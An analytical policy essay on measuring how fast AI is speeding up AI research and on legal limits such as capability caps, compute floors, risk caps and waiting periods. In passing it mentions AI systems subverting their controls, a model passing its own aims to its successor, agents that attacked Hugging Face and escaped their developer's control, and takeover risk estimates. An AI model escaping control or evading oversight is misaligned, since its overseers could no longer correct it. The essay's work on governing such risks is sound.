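A more direct approach is to measure how much of the research AI does. Anthropic, for example, put the share of work that Claude "leads" at 26%. To calculate such a figure, a company has to divide its research into tasks, choose how to weight them, and rate how much AI contributed to each. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

If AI does a share p of the work instantly and people take as long as before over the rest, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. This is 1.35 times as fast at 26%, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. Near full automation, a small error in the share therefore produces a large error in the estimated speed. The true speed could be lower than the formula gives, because AI takes time over its part of the work, or higher, because people may get faster at theirs.

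AI also changes what work people attempt. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). If most of the extra experiments are ones nobody thought worth doing before, AI's share of the work rises much faster than the value of the results. A company could also raise or lower the share just by dividing tasks differently.

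People have nevertheless started to extrapolate the trend. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. He may be right, but the trend covers only a short period, and the tasks that AI has yet to take over could be the hardest.

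The amount of code that staff produce is a related measure. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how an eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic would affect a researcher's total output. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone more than doubled output. The result depends heavily on that assumption, since AI tends to make code easy to produce and therefore plentiful. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion, and that no one else checked the mathematics.

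In March 2026, researchers proposed a broader set of indicators for the automation of AI research. They include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than wages, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. The indicators are partly meant to show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work and whether human oversight is keeping pace, neither of which a capability score can show.

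Each of these indicators can also change for a less worrying reason. Spending shifts towards chips when AI replaces staff, but also when chips become more expensive. Researchers may spend less time reviewing AI's work because it has become more reliable or because they have stopped being careful. A rise in subversion incidents could come from worse behaviour or from better detection. These indicators would help an inspector understand an acceleration, but I would be surprised if any of them worked as a cap.

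### What staff report

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had earlier discussed staff surveys that gave factors of 2 and 4, and doubted that the real effects were so large.

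METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, by clicking an emoji, and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. Programmers can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still be bad at judging how much time a tool saves them.

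Even an accurate poll answer would have to be converted from staff productivity into the speed of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers AI that is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. Its best guess is that AI progress would become only 1.75 times as fast, partly because faster staff still have to share the same chips. If the relationship follows a simple power law, a true factor of 12 would make progress about 2.7 times as fast. The polls therefore differ less from other estimates than they seem to, though Redwood Research thought even a true factor of 4 was very unlikely at the time.

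Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey when it argued, in its February 2026 risk report, that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR thought the survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

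That objection applies to any rule based only on whether a model can replace a researcher. The pace of progress could double while the model still can't replace one, and something like this seems to have happened by October.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessors did not ask to try the unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's records for the scores.

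The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models the company had never released. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

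METR's overall estimate, that the current pace is double that of March 2024 to October 2025, also drew on interviews and other internal data. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Team members disagreed, but most staff on the project accepted the estimate. thezvi notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

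The figure of 1.9 is sensitive to choices that have no obvious right answer:

| What changes | Estimated acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other assumptions about how benchmark difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not these choices. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so better statistics would not show which one is right. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate of 1.7 comes from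 Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The shape of the acceleration is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted quite well. METR argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. The distinction matters for a cap because a steeper slope, unlike a one-time jump, keeps adding capability.

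Outsiders can do little to settle these questions because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, since helping developers go faster would make the problem worse. But it is a reason to show the evidence to an inspector in confidence, and it does not make the published figure more reliable.

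### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR also thought that AI's contribution had grown over time, and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, where the company confidently attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

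The 80% figure is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

Suppose a rule limits AI-attributable acceleration to 2, and METR's central estimates are exactly right. The rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. There are at least three ways to calculate AI's contribution.

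- By addition, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase of 1, so AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to 1.8.
- By multiplication, AI and the other causes each multiply the rate. AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the other causes contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Together they make 2.
- By comparison with a world without the extra help, progress would have run at 1.2. The actual rate of 2 is 1.67 times as fast as that.

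All three results are below the limit, although the total pace is exactly 2. If progress has only doubled and other causes helped at all, AI's contribution cannot reach 2 on any of these methods. But METR considered a wide range of total rates plausible, and towards the top of that range, not all three results stay below the limit.

| Total rate of progress | By addition | By multiplication | Compared with no extra help |
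| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.14 |

If AI's share is held at 80%, a developer reaches the limit at a total rate of 2.25 using the addition formula, 2.38 using multiplication and 2.67 using comparison. A developer with a total rate of 2.5 would therefore exceed the limit if the rule used addition or multiplication, but not if it used comparison.

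AI was already helping researchers between March 2024 and October 2025, so the old rate of 1 includes some of its contribution. METR's before-and-after comparison measures only the additional help since then, and the full effect of AI compared with having none must be larger. Applying a rule that limits progress to twice what it would be "without AI" requires an estimate of that full effect, which the comparison does not provide.

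### What error does to a limit

Anthropic's August risk report shows how difficult measurement becomes near a threshold. The company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), it was less confident in that claim than before, partly because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

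These methods can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right as a description, but a cap requires a yes-or-no answer about whether the threshold has been crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought when she read the November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its own 2-times threshold.

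METR's confidence interval runs from about 21% below its estimate to 47% above it. If later measurements were equally uncertain, an inspector could be confident that the true rate was below 2 only if the estimate was under about 1.4, and above 2 only if the estimate was over about 2.5. Any estimate in between would be inconclusive, and disagreement about benchmark difficulty would add further uncertainty.

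The rule therefore has to say who bears the burden of proof, rather than leave that to whoever reads the results. If the developer must show that it is within the limit, a limit of 2 works like a limit of 1.4 and will stop some developers who are actually under 2. If the inspector must show a breach, the same limit works like one of 2.5 and lets some real breaches through. Lawmakers could reasonably choose either, depending on how they weigh delay against irreversible harm.

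More data would narrow the interval, but collecting it takes time. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate the change in slope, and by the time it published, Anthropic had finished training the unreleased models behind the speed-up. A measured rate of progress can justify slowing the next cycle, but it comes too late to control the cycle being measured. To control a cycle in progress, an inspector needs to test each model before that model starts work on its successor, even if the test is cruder than a measured rate.

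## Caps on capability, and compute limits as a substitute

Even if inspectors could measure capability perfectly, lawmakers would still have to decide what to limit. A level cap limits how capable any new model may be. A gain cap limits how much capability a developer may add in one cycle or one year. A research-model cap limits the capability of models that help build other models, but lets developers train and sell more capable models for other uses.

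### Three caps on one loop

Imagine a developer whose best model scores 170 on a benchmark index like the ECI. Every four months it finishes a successor that scores 5 points higher, so it gains 15 points a year. Lawmakers consider three rules:

- Level cap: nobody may train a model that scores above 185.
- Gain cap: nobody may add more than 10 points in a year.
- Research-model cap: nobody may use a model that scores above 175 for AI research.

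The effect of the research-model cap depends on how much the developer relies on its newest models. Suppose its staff could add 9 points a year with help from a 175-point model.

| Best model's score | No cap | Level cap | Gain cap | Research-model cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 1 year | 185 | 185 | 180 | 181 |
| After 3 years | 215 | 185 | 200 | 199 |
| After 6 years | 260 | 185 | 230 | 226 |

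The level cap has no effect for a year and then stops all further progress. It makes most sense when a danger comes with a particular level of ability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon. But nobody knows a model's exact score until training is over, so a developer aiming for 184 could end up with 188. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the developer must delete that model or may keep it locked away. A model can also become more capable after training, when someone writes better software for running it as an agent, so inspectors would need to test it again.

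The gain cap slows this loop by a third but doesn't stop it. It would slow a faster loop more. If AI's help doubled the pace to 30 points a year, the developer could still add only 10.

A gain cap has to apply to any 12-month period. If the limit were 5 points per cycle instead of 10 per year, the developer could finish a successor every two months and gain 30 points a year without breaking the rule. A limit per calendar year would let it add 10 points in December and another 10 in January.

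Under the research-model cap, better models no longer speed up the work on their successors. The more AI's help matters, the more the cap slows this loop, so the developer loses little speed if that help matters as little as Naam and Lambert think. The cap also postpones the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage AI research or pass its own aims to its successor.

But people can keep improving models, so after six years there is a model at 226, which thieves can steal and customers can misuse. A customer could also use that model for AI research, so the cap would have to bind everyone with access to the model. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group known for detailed scenarios of AI's future, argues that a single country could hold such a cap at a fixed level only if the level was fairly high. The group prefers a version based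 on a model's age.

### Small steps that add up

Under a limit of 10 points a year, a developer could still go in four years from a model that fails almost every task on a benchmark to one that passes almost every task. Take a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 190 and a steepness of 0.2. By the ECI formula from the previous section, the model at 170 scores about 2%. If its successors gain the full 10 points each year, they score about 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. On Epoch AI's scale, two years of growth at this limit would cover the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

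Each model looks much like the one before it, so a reviewer who compares only successive models may never see a reason to object. Lawmakers could fix this by also measuring gains from a fixed baseline, such as the last model to pass a full safety review. If the rule allowed a gain of 10 points in any year and 20 points since the last full review, a developer that gained 10 points every year would have to stop after two years until it passed another review.

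### Caps that move

A cap fixed at 185 is hard to defend indefinitely, because safety methods improve and a model that nobody could handle today may be manageable in three years. Several proposals would therefore let the cap rise as safety and security measures catch up. Amodei gave the reason in his September essay when he argued for slowing capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

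His November essay made this the fifth of his principles for legislation. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block the training or deployment of a model above certain capability thresholds if it lacked safeguards to match. A developer could therefore raise its limit by improving its safeguards.

Suppose the invented loop has a threshold every 10 points, and the developer must satisfy a regulator before crossing each one. The loop takes eight months to gain 10 points. If the next set of safeguards takes six months to build, the developer can have them ready in time and loses no time. If they take 20 months, progress falls to 6 points a year. A moving cap therefore gives the developer a strong commercial reason to work on safety, because safety work becomes the quickest way to a better model.

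Anthropic has applied a mild version of this to itself. It postponed the main training run of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports that Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January. In the invented loop, six weeks amounts to less than 2 points. Anthropic also decides what counts as good enough, whereas under the fifth principle the regulator would decide.

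OpenAI proposed its own moving cap on the same day as Amodei's essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

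OpenAI wants to define these thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 8 equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests.

A developer can calculate perplexity on any text with little compute, but it would make a poor legal standard by itself. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. And it is unclear where to set a limit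 "relative to people", since nobody knows what perplexity corresponds to thinking slightly better than a person.

The writer Mike Brock would object to the whole idea of capping capability, because he argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites a collection of about 70 expert definitions of intelligence that do not quite agree. This is a serious problem for a cap on how "smart" AI may become. It matters less for a cap on a specified test, because regulators can limit a score without a theory of intelligence, though they still have to show that the score tracks the abilities that worry them.

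Amodei and OpenAI differ most on who should decide. Diario TI notes that OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies and does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants the law to give public authorities the power to block a model. He has welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

Either version depends on someone judging correctly that safeguards have caught up, and developers have a strong incentive to claim that they have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that anyone could specify the risk reports in Amodei's first principle so that a determined company would find them hard to game. If a cap rises based on such reports, companies could raise it by writing more convincing reports instead of building better safeguards.

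### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence altogether, meaning AI that exceeds people's intellectual abilities. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026, would make that prohibition permanent. It would also halt work on advanced AI for a time, until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams (2026).

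That definition is difficult to apply as it stands. If a system counts as superintelligent when it beats people at even one intellectual task, the ban covers chess programs. If it has to beat the best people at every task, a developer could stay within the law by leaving its model bad at one of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, uses the stricter reading. He told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper. A court would need a more specific definition that says which tasks and which humans to compare.

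An agency could define superintelligence by a test. It might choose ten fields, such as AI research, hacking, biology and persuasion, recruit a panel of specialists in each, and classify a model as superintelligent if it beats the panels in at least eight of them. People would argue about the numbers, but an inspector could apply the rule.

Timing is a harder problem, because an inspector can run such a test only on a model that exists, and the bill's supporters want nobody to build a model that crosses the line. The agency would therefore have to stop developers far enough below the line that an unexpectedly good training run could not cross it, which in practice is a fixed level cap.

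The definition may also miss what its drafters care about. Casar says that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", which is different from banning AI smarter than people. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their developer's control. Yet Kokotajlo says superintelligence definitely does not exist yet, so a ban based on intelligence would not have applied to them.

The temporary pause would affect the invented loop much sooner than the permanent ban, stopping the developer at a score of 170 rather than at some unknown higher score. Lawmakers would need to define "advanced", but they could use a list of companies or an amount of compute. If Congress failed to agree on comprehensive regulations, the pause could continue for years, although its sponsors call it temporary.

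### Limits on compute

Because capability is hard to measure, some people would rather limit the compute used to improve AI. A developer needs chips to run experiments, train models and run the AI systems that do research. A limit on the size of training runs covers only one of these uses. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting all three by controlling how companies allocate their chips.

The US government would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies could keep earning money from the models they already have, so the rule should cost them less than leaving chips idle.

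If the first floor rises to 100%, the rule becomes a pause. A company may run chips only to serve customers and must switch off the rest, so it has no compute to train a new model. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap that the government could impose almost immediately while it prepares something better. But staff could still find cheaper ways to run existing models during the pause, and a company that expected one could generate training data beforehand and use it afterward.

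Companies could also disguise research as customer service. Suppose a developer sells model access to a friendly firm, which uses it to produce millions of worked solutions to coding problems and sells them back as training data. The chips would be serving an outside customer, but their output would be used to train the developer's next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. Auditors inside the company would check that it follows these rules and how it divides its compute.

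### Why the safety research has to be public

To enforce the 25% floor, a regulator would have to keep checking whether each project is really safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. The company knows far more about the project than any regulator does and has a reason to call as much of its work as possible "safety".

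Requiring companies to publish their safety work makes it less important to distinguish that work from capabilities work. Suppose a company spends $10 million of its safety compute on a technique that makes training cheaper. If it can keep the technique secret, it gains an advantage over its rivals. If it has to publish the code and results, its rivals get for free what it paid $10 million to develop, so it would do better to spend that compute on something else. An inspector then mainly has to check whether the company published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

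This removes one company's advantage, but it does not stop the industry from advancing. If a safety project produces a good way to train models, every developer can use it, including those in other countries. The AI Futures Project allows for some of this in its modelling by assuming that the 25% spent on safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% of direct capability research would.

Too much openness can also make the research worse. If a company had to publish everything, it would avoid using its best models and production code in safety experiments, since competitors could copy them. Its researchers might then study systems that differ from the ones people need to make safe. To avoid this, the proposal would exempt some material in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further redactions. The auditors would still make sure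 any progress in capabilities became public.

The AI Futures Project is unsure how well this would work, so it suggests starting with a floor of around 5%. Little harm would follow even if companies effectively used the whole 5% for capabilities. The government could adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to be helping safety more than capabilities, then raise the floor to 25%.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

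Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and used to spend 60 of them on capability research. Under the two floors, it has 5 units left for capability research, plus the equivalent of another 5 from its safety research. The total initially falls from 60 to 10, a cut of more than 80%.

But algorithms keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, 10 units can do as much after about 20 months as 60 units could at the start. At ten times a year, this takes about nine months. Cunningham and colleagues cited these two estimates, which are both for a world without the limit. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so the floors would slow this progress too, and the true times should be longer. Nobody knows by how much, partly because AI systems might learn to get more from each experiment.

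New chips weaken the limit as well, because the floors are percentages. If the company doubles its stock of chips, the 5% it may use for capability research becomes twice as much compute. A severe limit can therefore become a loose one without anyone breaking or changing the rule.

For this reason the AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities too, using something like the ECI with some secret benchmarks, and adjust the floors in response. Compute limits therefore still have some of the measurement problems of a capability cap, but those problems are less urgent. If the index is wrong by a few points, the government sets the floors slightly too high or too low for a while, whereas under a level cap the same error could determine whether a company may train its next model.

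The AI Futures Project also objects to its own compute floors because a floor set at a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research. Limiting which models may do research comes closer to this, because in the group's modelling it allows faster progress than compute floors when models are weaker and slower progress when they are more capable. The group recommends choosing one of the two approaches rather than imposing both.

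The group's members also disagree about when to begin. All of them would slow development aggressively once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, and their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting now would clearly be good, and others consider it neutral or only slightly good. They all support trying moderate limits immediately, so that government and companies learn how to run them.

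### A cap on risk

Capability and compute are both proxies for danger. Danger also depends on how carefully people handle a model, so a weaker model may be more dangerous than a very capable one. The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal rule would limit the danger itself. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's probability of causing a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would require the company to keep that probability below a set limit.

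The proposal includes an example with three frontier companies and made-up but serious numbers. The assessors expect 18 months at full speed between AI that can do all coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%. They think that with good regulation, the United States could reduce this to about 40% and still stay ahead of China.

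Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent risk r, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

> total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^54

To keep the total risk at 40%, r must be 0.94%, or roughly 1% per company per month. The full-speed total of 75% corresponds to a monthly risk of about 2.5% per company, so the rule would require each company to cut its monthly risk by more than half. The AI Futures Project says the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the limit would have to be above 1% in the most dangerous months.

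The calculation appears to assume the 18 months of the full-speed case, even though the rule is partly meant to slow things down. If the period lasted 30 months, a risk of 1% per company per month would add up to about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.57% per company. A risk cap must therefore limit the total risk as well as the monthly risk, or a company could take a larger overall risk just by going more slowly.

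Even the lower figure is very high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over every hour, a 1% monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or roughly 14,000 times as high. The outcome could also include human extinction. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the comparison but still doubts that companies could easily reduce the risk to 1% a month, because so much would be changing so quickly.

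The group prefers a risk cap mainly because it gives companies credit for anything that makes them safer, whether or not it slows them down. For example, if a training method cost ten times as much but produced models whose reasoning people could follow, a company that used it would fall behind under a compute floor but would be allowed to go further under a risk cap. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor, a compute limit would let the company keep using that model at the same reduced pace, whereas a risk cap would push the company to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem.

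The doubts are just as substantial. Assessors would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and experience would correct their estimates very slowly. If the true risk were 1% per company per month, there would still be a 58% chance of getting through the 18 months without a catastrophe. At 0.1%, the chance would be 95%, so getting through that period safely would do little to show which figure was right.

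The choice of assessors could also decide the result. If three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%, the average is 1.5% and the company must cut back. If someone who agrees with the first two replaces the third, the company passes. Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers compute floors harder to abuse in this way, because they apply equally to every frontier company and a breach is easier to prove.

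It raises two other problems. A company might keep its short-term risk low while neglecting research that takes several years to pay off. The company might also create risks that never appear in its own assessment, for instance by developing a model that a less careful competitor steals.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further. Common Dreams reports that they expect case-by-case regulation to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They were criticising Amodei's proposals, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a rule that requires assessors to tell a 0.9% risk from a 1.1% risk. A risk cap seems best developed alongside a simpler limit, and the AI Futures Project itself would introduce it last.

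### The international version

A limit in one country gains time only until other countries catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. US limits alone could therefore gain perhaps a year, while an agreement that covered both countries could gain many years and possibly decades.

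The same group described such an agreement in a long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when companies would otherwise have built it.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal rests on four principles. The two governments prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so that progress stays closer to its historical pace. They require developers to publish what happens in frontier training centres, including model architectures and training methods. They allow several companies in several countries to reach similar levels, so that no single project gets far ahead. They also make progress reversible, so any computing power added after the deal would be lost if the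 deal collapsed.

The AI Futures Project recommends openness about all AI research, which goes well beyond publishing safety research. It recommends this only as part of an international deal, because a country that did it alone would be giving its methods away. If both sides publish everything, neither loses an advantage to the other, and hidden research on more capable models becomes easier to spot.

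Each country would also need to know where the other's chips are. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States in the scenario can be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are at sites where American officials can audit their use, and China has similar assurance about American chips. The small remainder matters more as algorithms improve, for the same reason that a compute floor weakens over time.

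During a long agreement, both countries may accumulate chips that they are not using to advance AI. If the deal collapses after eight years, they could turn all of those chips to automated research at once, and the resulting race could be faster than the one they had prevented. A short domestic limit mostly avoids this danger. For a long agreement, Plan A would let each side destroy the other's newer chips if the deal breaks down, for example with kill switches that the rival controls.

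In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the United States and China reach their deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret this order, because he now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first. He expects it to be easier to achieve, and he thinks China would be more likely to join a system that the United States was already running.

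## Waiting periods before a new model may improve the next

A legislature that wants to slow an automated improvement loop can impose a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to make future models more capable. The legislature then does not have to decide how capable models may become. The developer can train as powerful a model as it likes and, if other rules allow, sell it, but must use older tools for research on the next model until the wait ends.

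### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period as one of the five principles for legislation in his second pacing essay. The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes at length the main passage, in which Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to make the calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI cannot achieve this yet but may be able to soon, and he considers it dangerous for any company to allow.

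A law has to draw a line somewhere between these extremes, and Amodei proposes a waiting period rather than a list of research tasks AI may do. A developer would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested letting the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted, so he may have the same body in mind for the waiting period.

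*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Control rods slow a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons that would otherwise split more atoms. A waiting period instead delays one model's effect on the next without reducing it. Suppose model A helps build model B, which helps build model C. Under a 90-day wait, A cannot do this work until 90 days after its own training, so B must finish at least 90 days after A, and C at least 90 days after B. Such a chain can therefore have at most about four links a year, compared with about six under a 60-day wait and 26 under a 14-day wait. The rule does not limit how much capability each link adds.

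A waiting period also does not require anyone to test the model. Unless someone extends it, the wait ends on day 90 whatever testers have found, and a model with a hidden flaw can then pass it on to the next model. Amodei's other principles would fill this gap. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, they would require government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models, and would allow regulators to block internal training or deployment.

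### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Mathur adds that the restriction does not cover security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. According to The Straits Times, Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation.

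The rule may delay Anthropic's capability research by fewer than 14 days per model, because the wait starts when training ends and, even without the rule, a careful company would test a new model before letting staff use it. If those tests take ten days, the rule adds four days of delay, and if they take three weeks, it adds none.

Anthropic announced several other delays in the same essay, and some of the news coverage confused them. The best known is the six-week postponement of pretraining, the long main run that produces a new base model. Nolan (2026) is headlined *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but the article explains that Anthropic postponed training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects attempts to use a model for harm. Johnson reports that Anthropic limited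 its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Of these measures, the 14-day wait is the only standing rule about using one model to improve the next.

The six weeks are still relevant to the loop in another way. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and is assessing significant new algorithms for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training. These assessments could matter most for a loop. If AI researchers found a training method that worked well but made a model's reasoning impossible to follow, every later model trained that way would be harder to inspect.

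Outsiders cannot check the dates because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original plan to start in November. But Anthropic's share prospectus gives some independent reason to believe that the delay happened. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to the pretraining of a new base model, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

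Anthropic chose 14 days, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to pressure to keep pace with competitors. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone might fear losing its lead. Häggström, who finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate, thinks Anthropic should accept the longer wait whatever its rivals do. How far the wait would set Anthropic back depends on how much its newest model helps with research.

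### What a wait does to a loop

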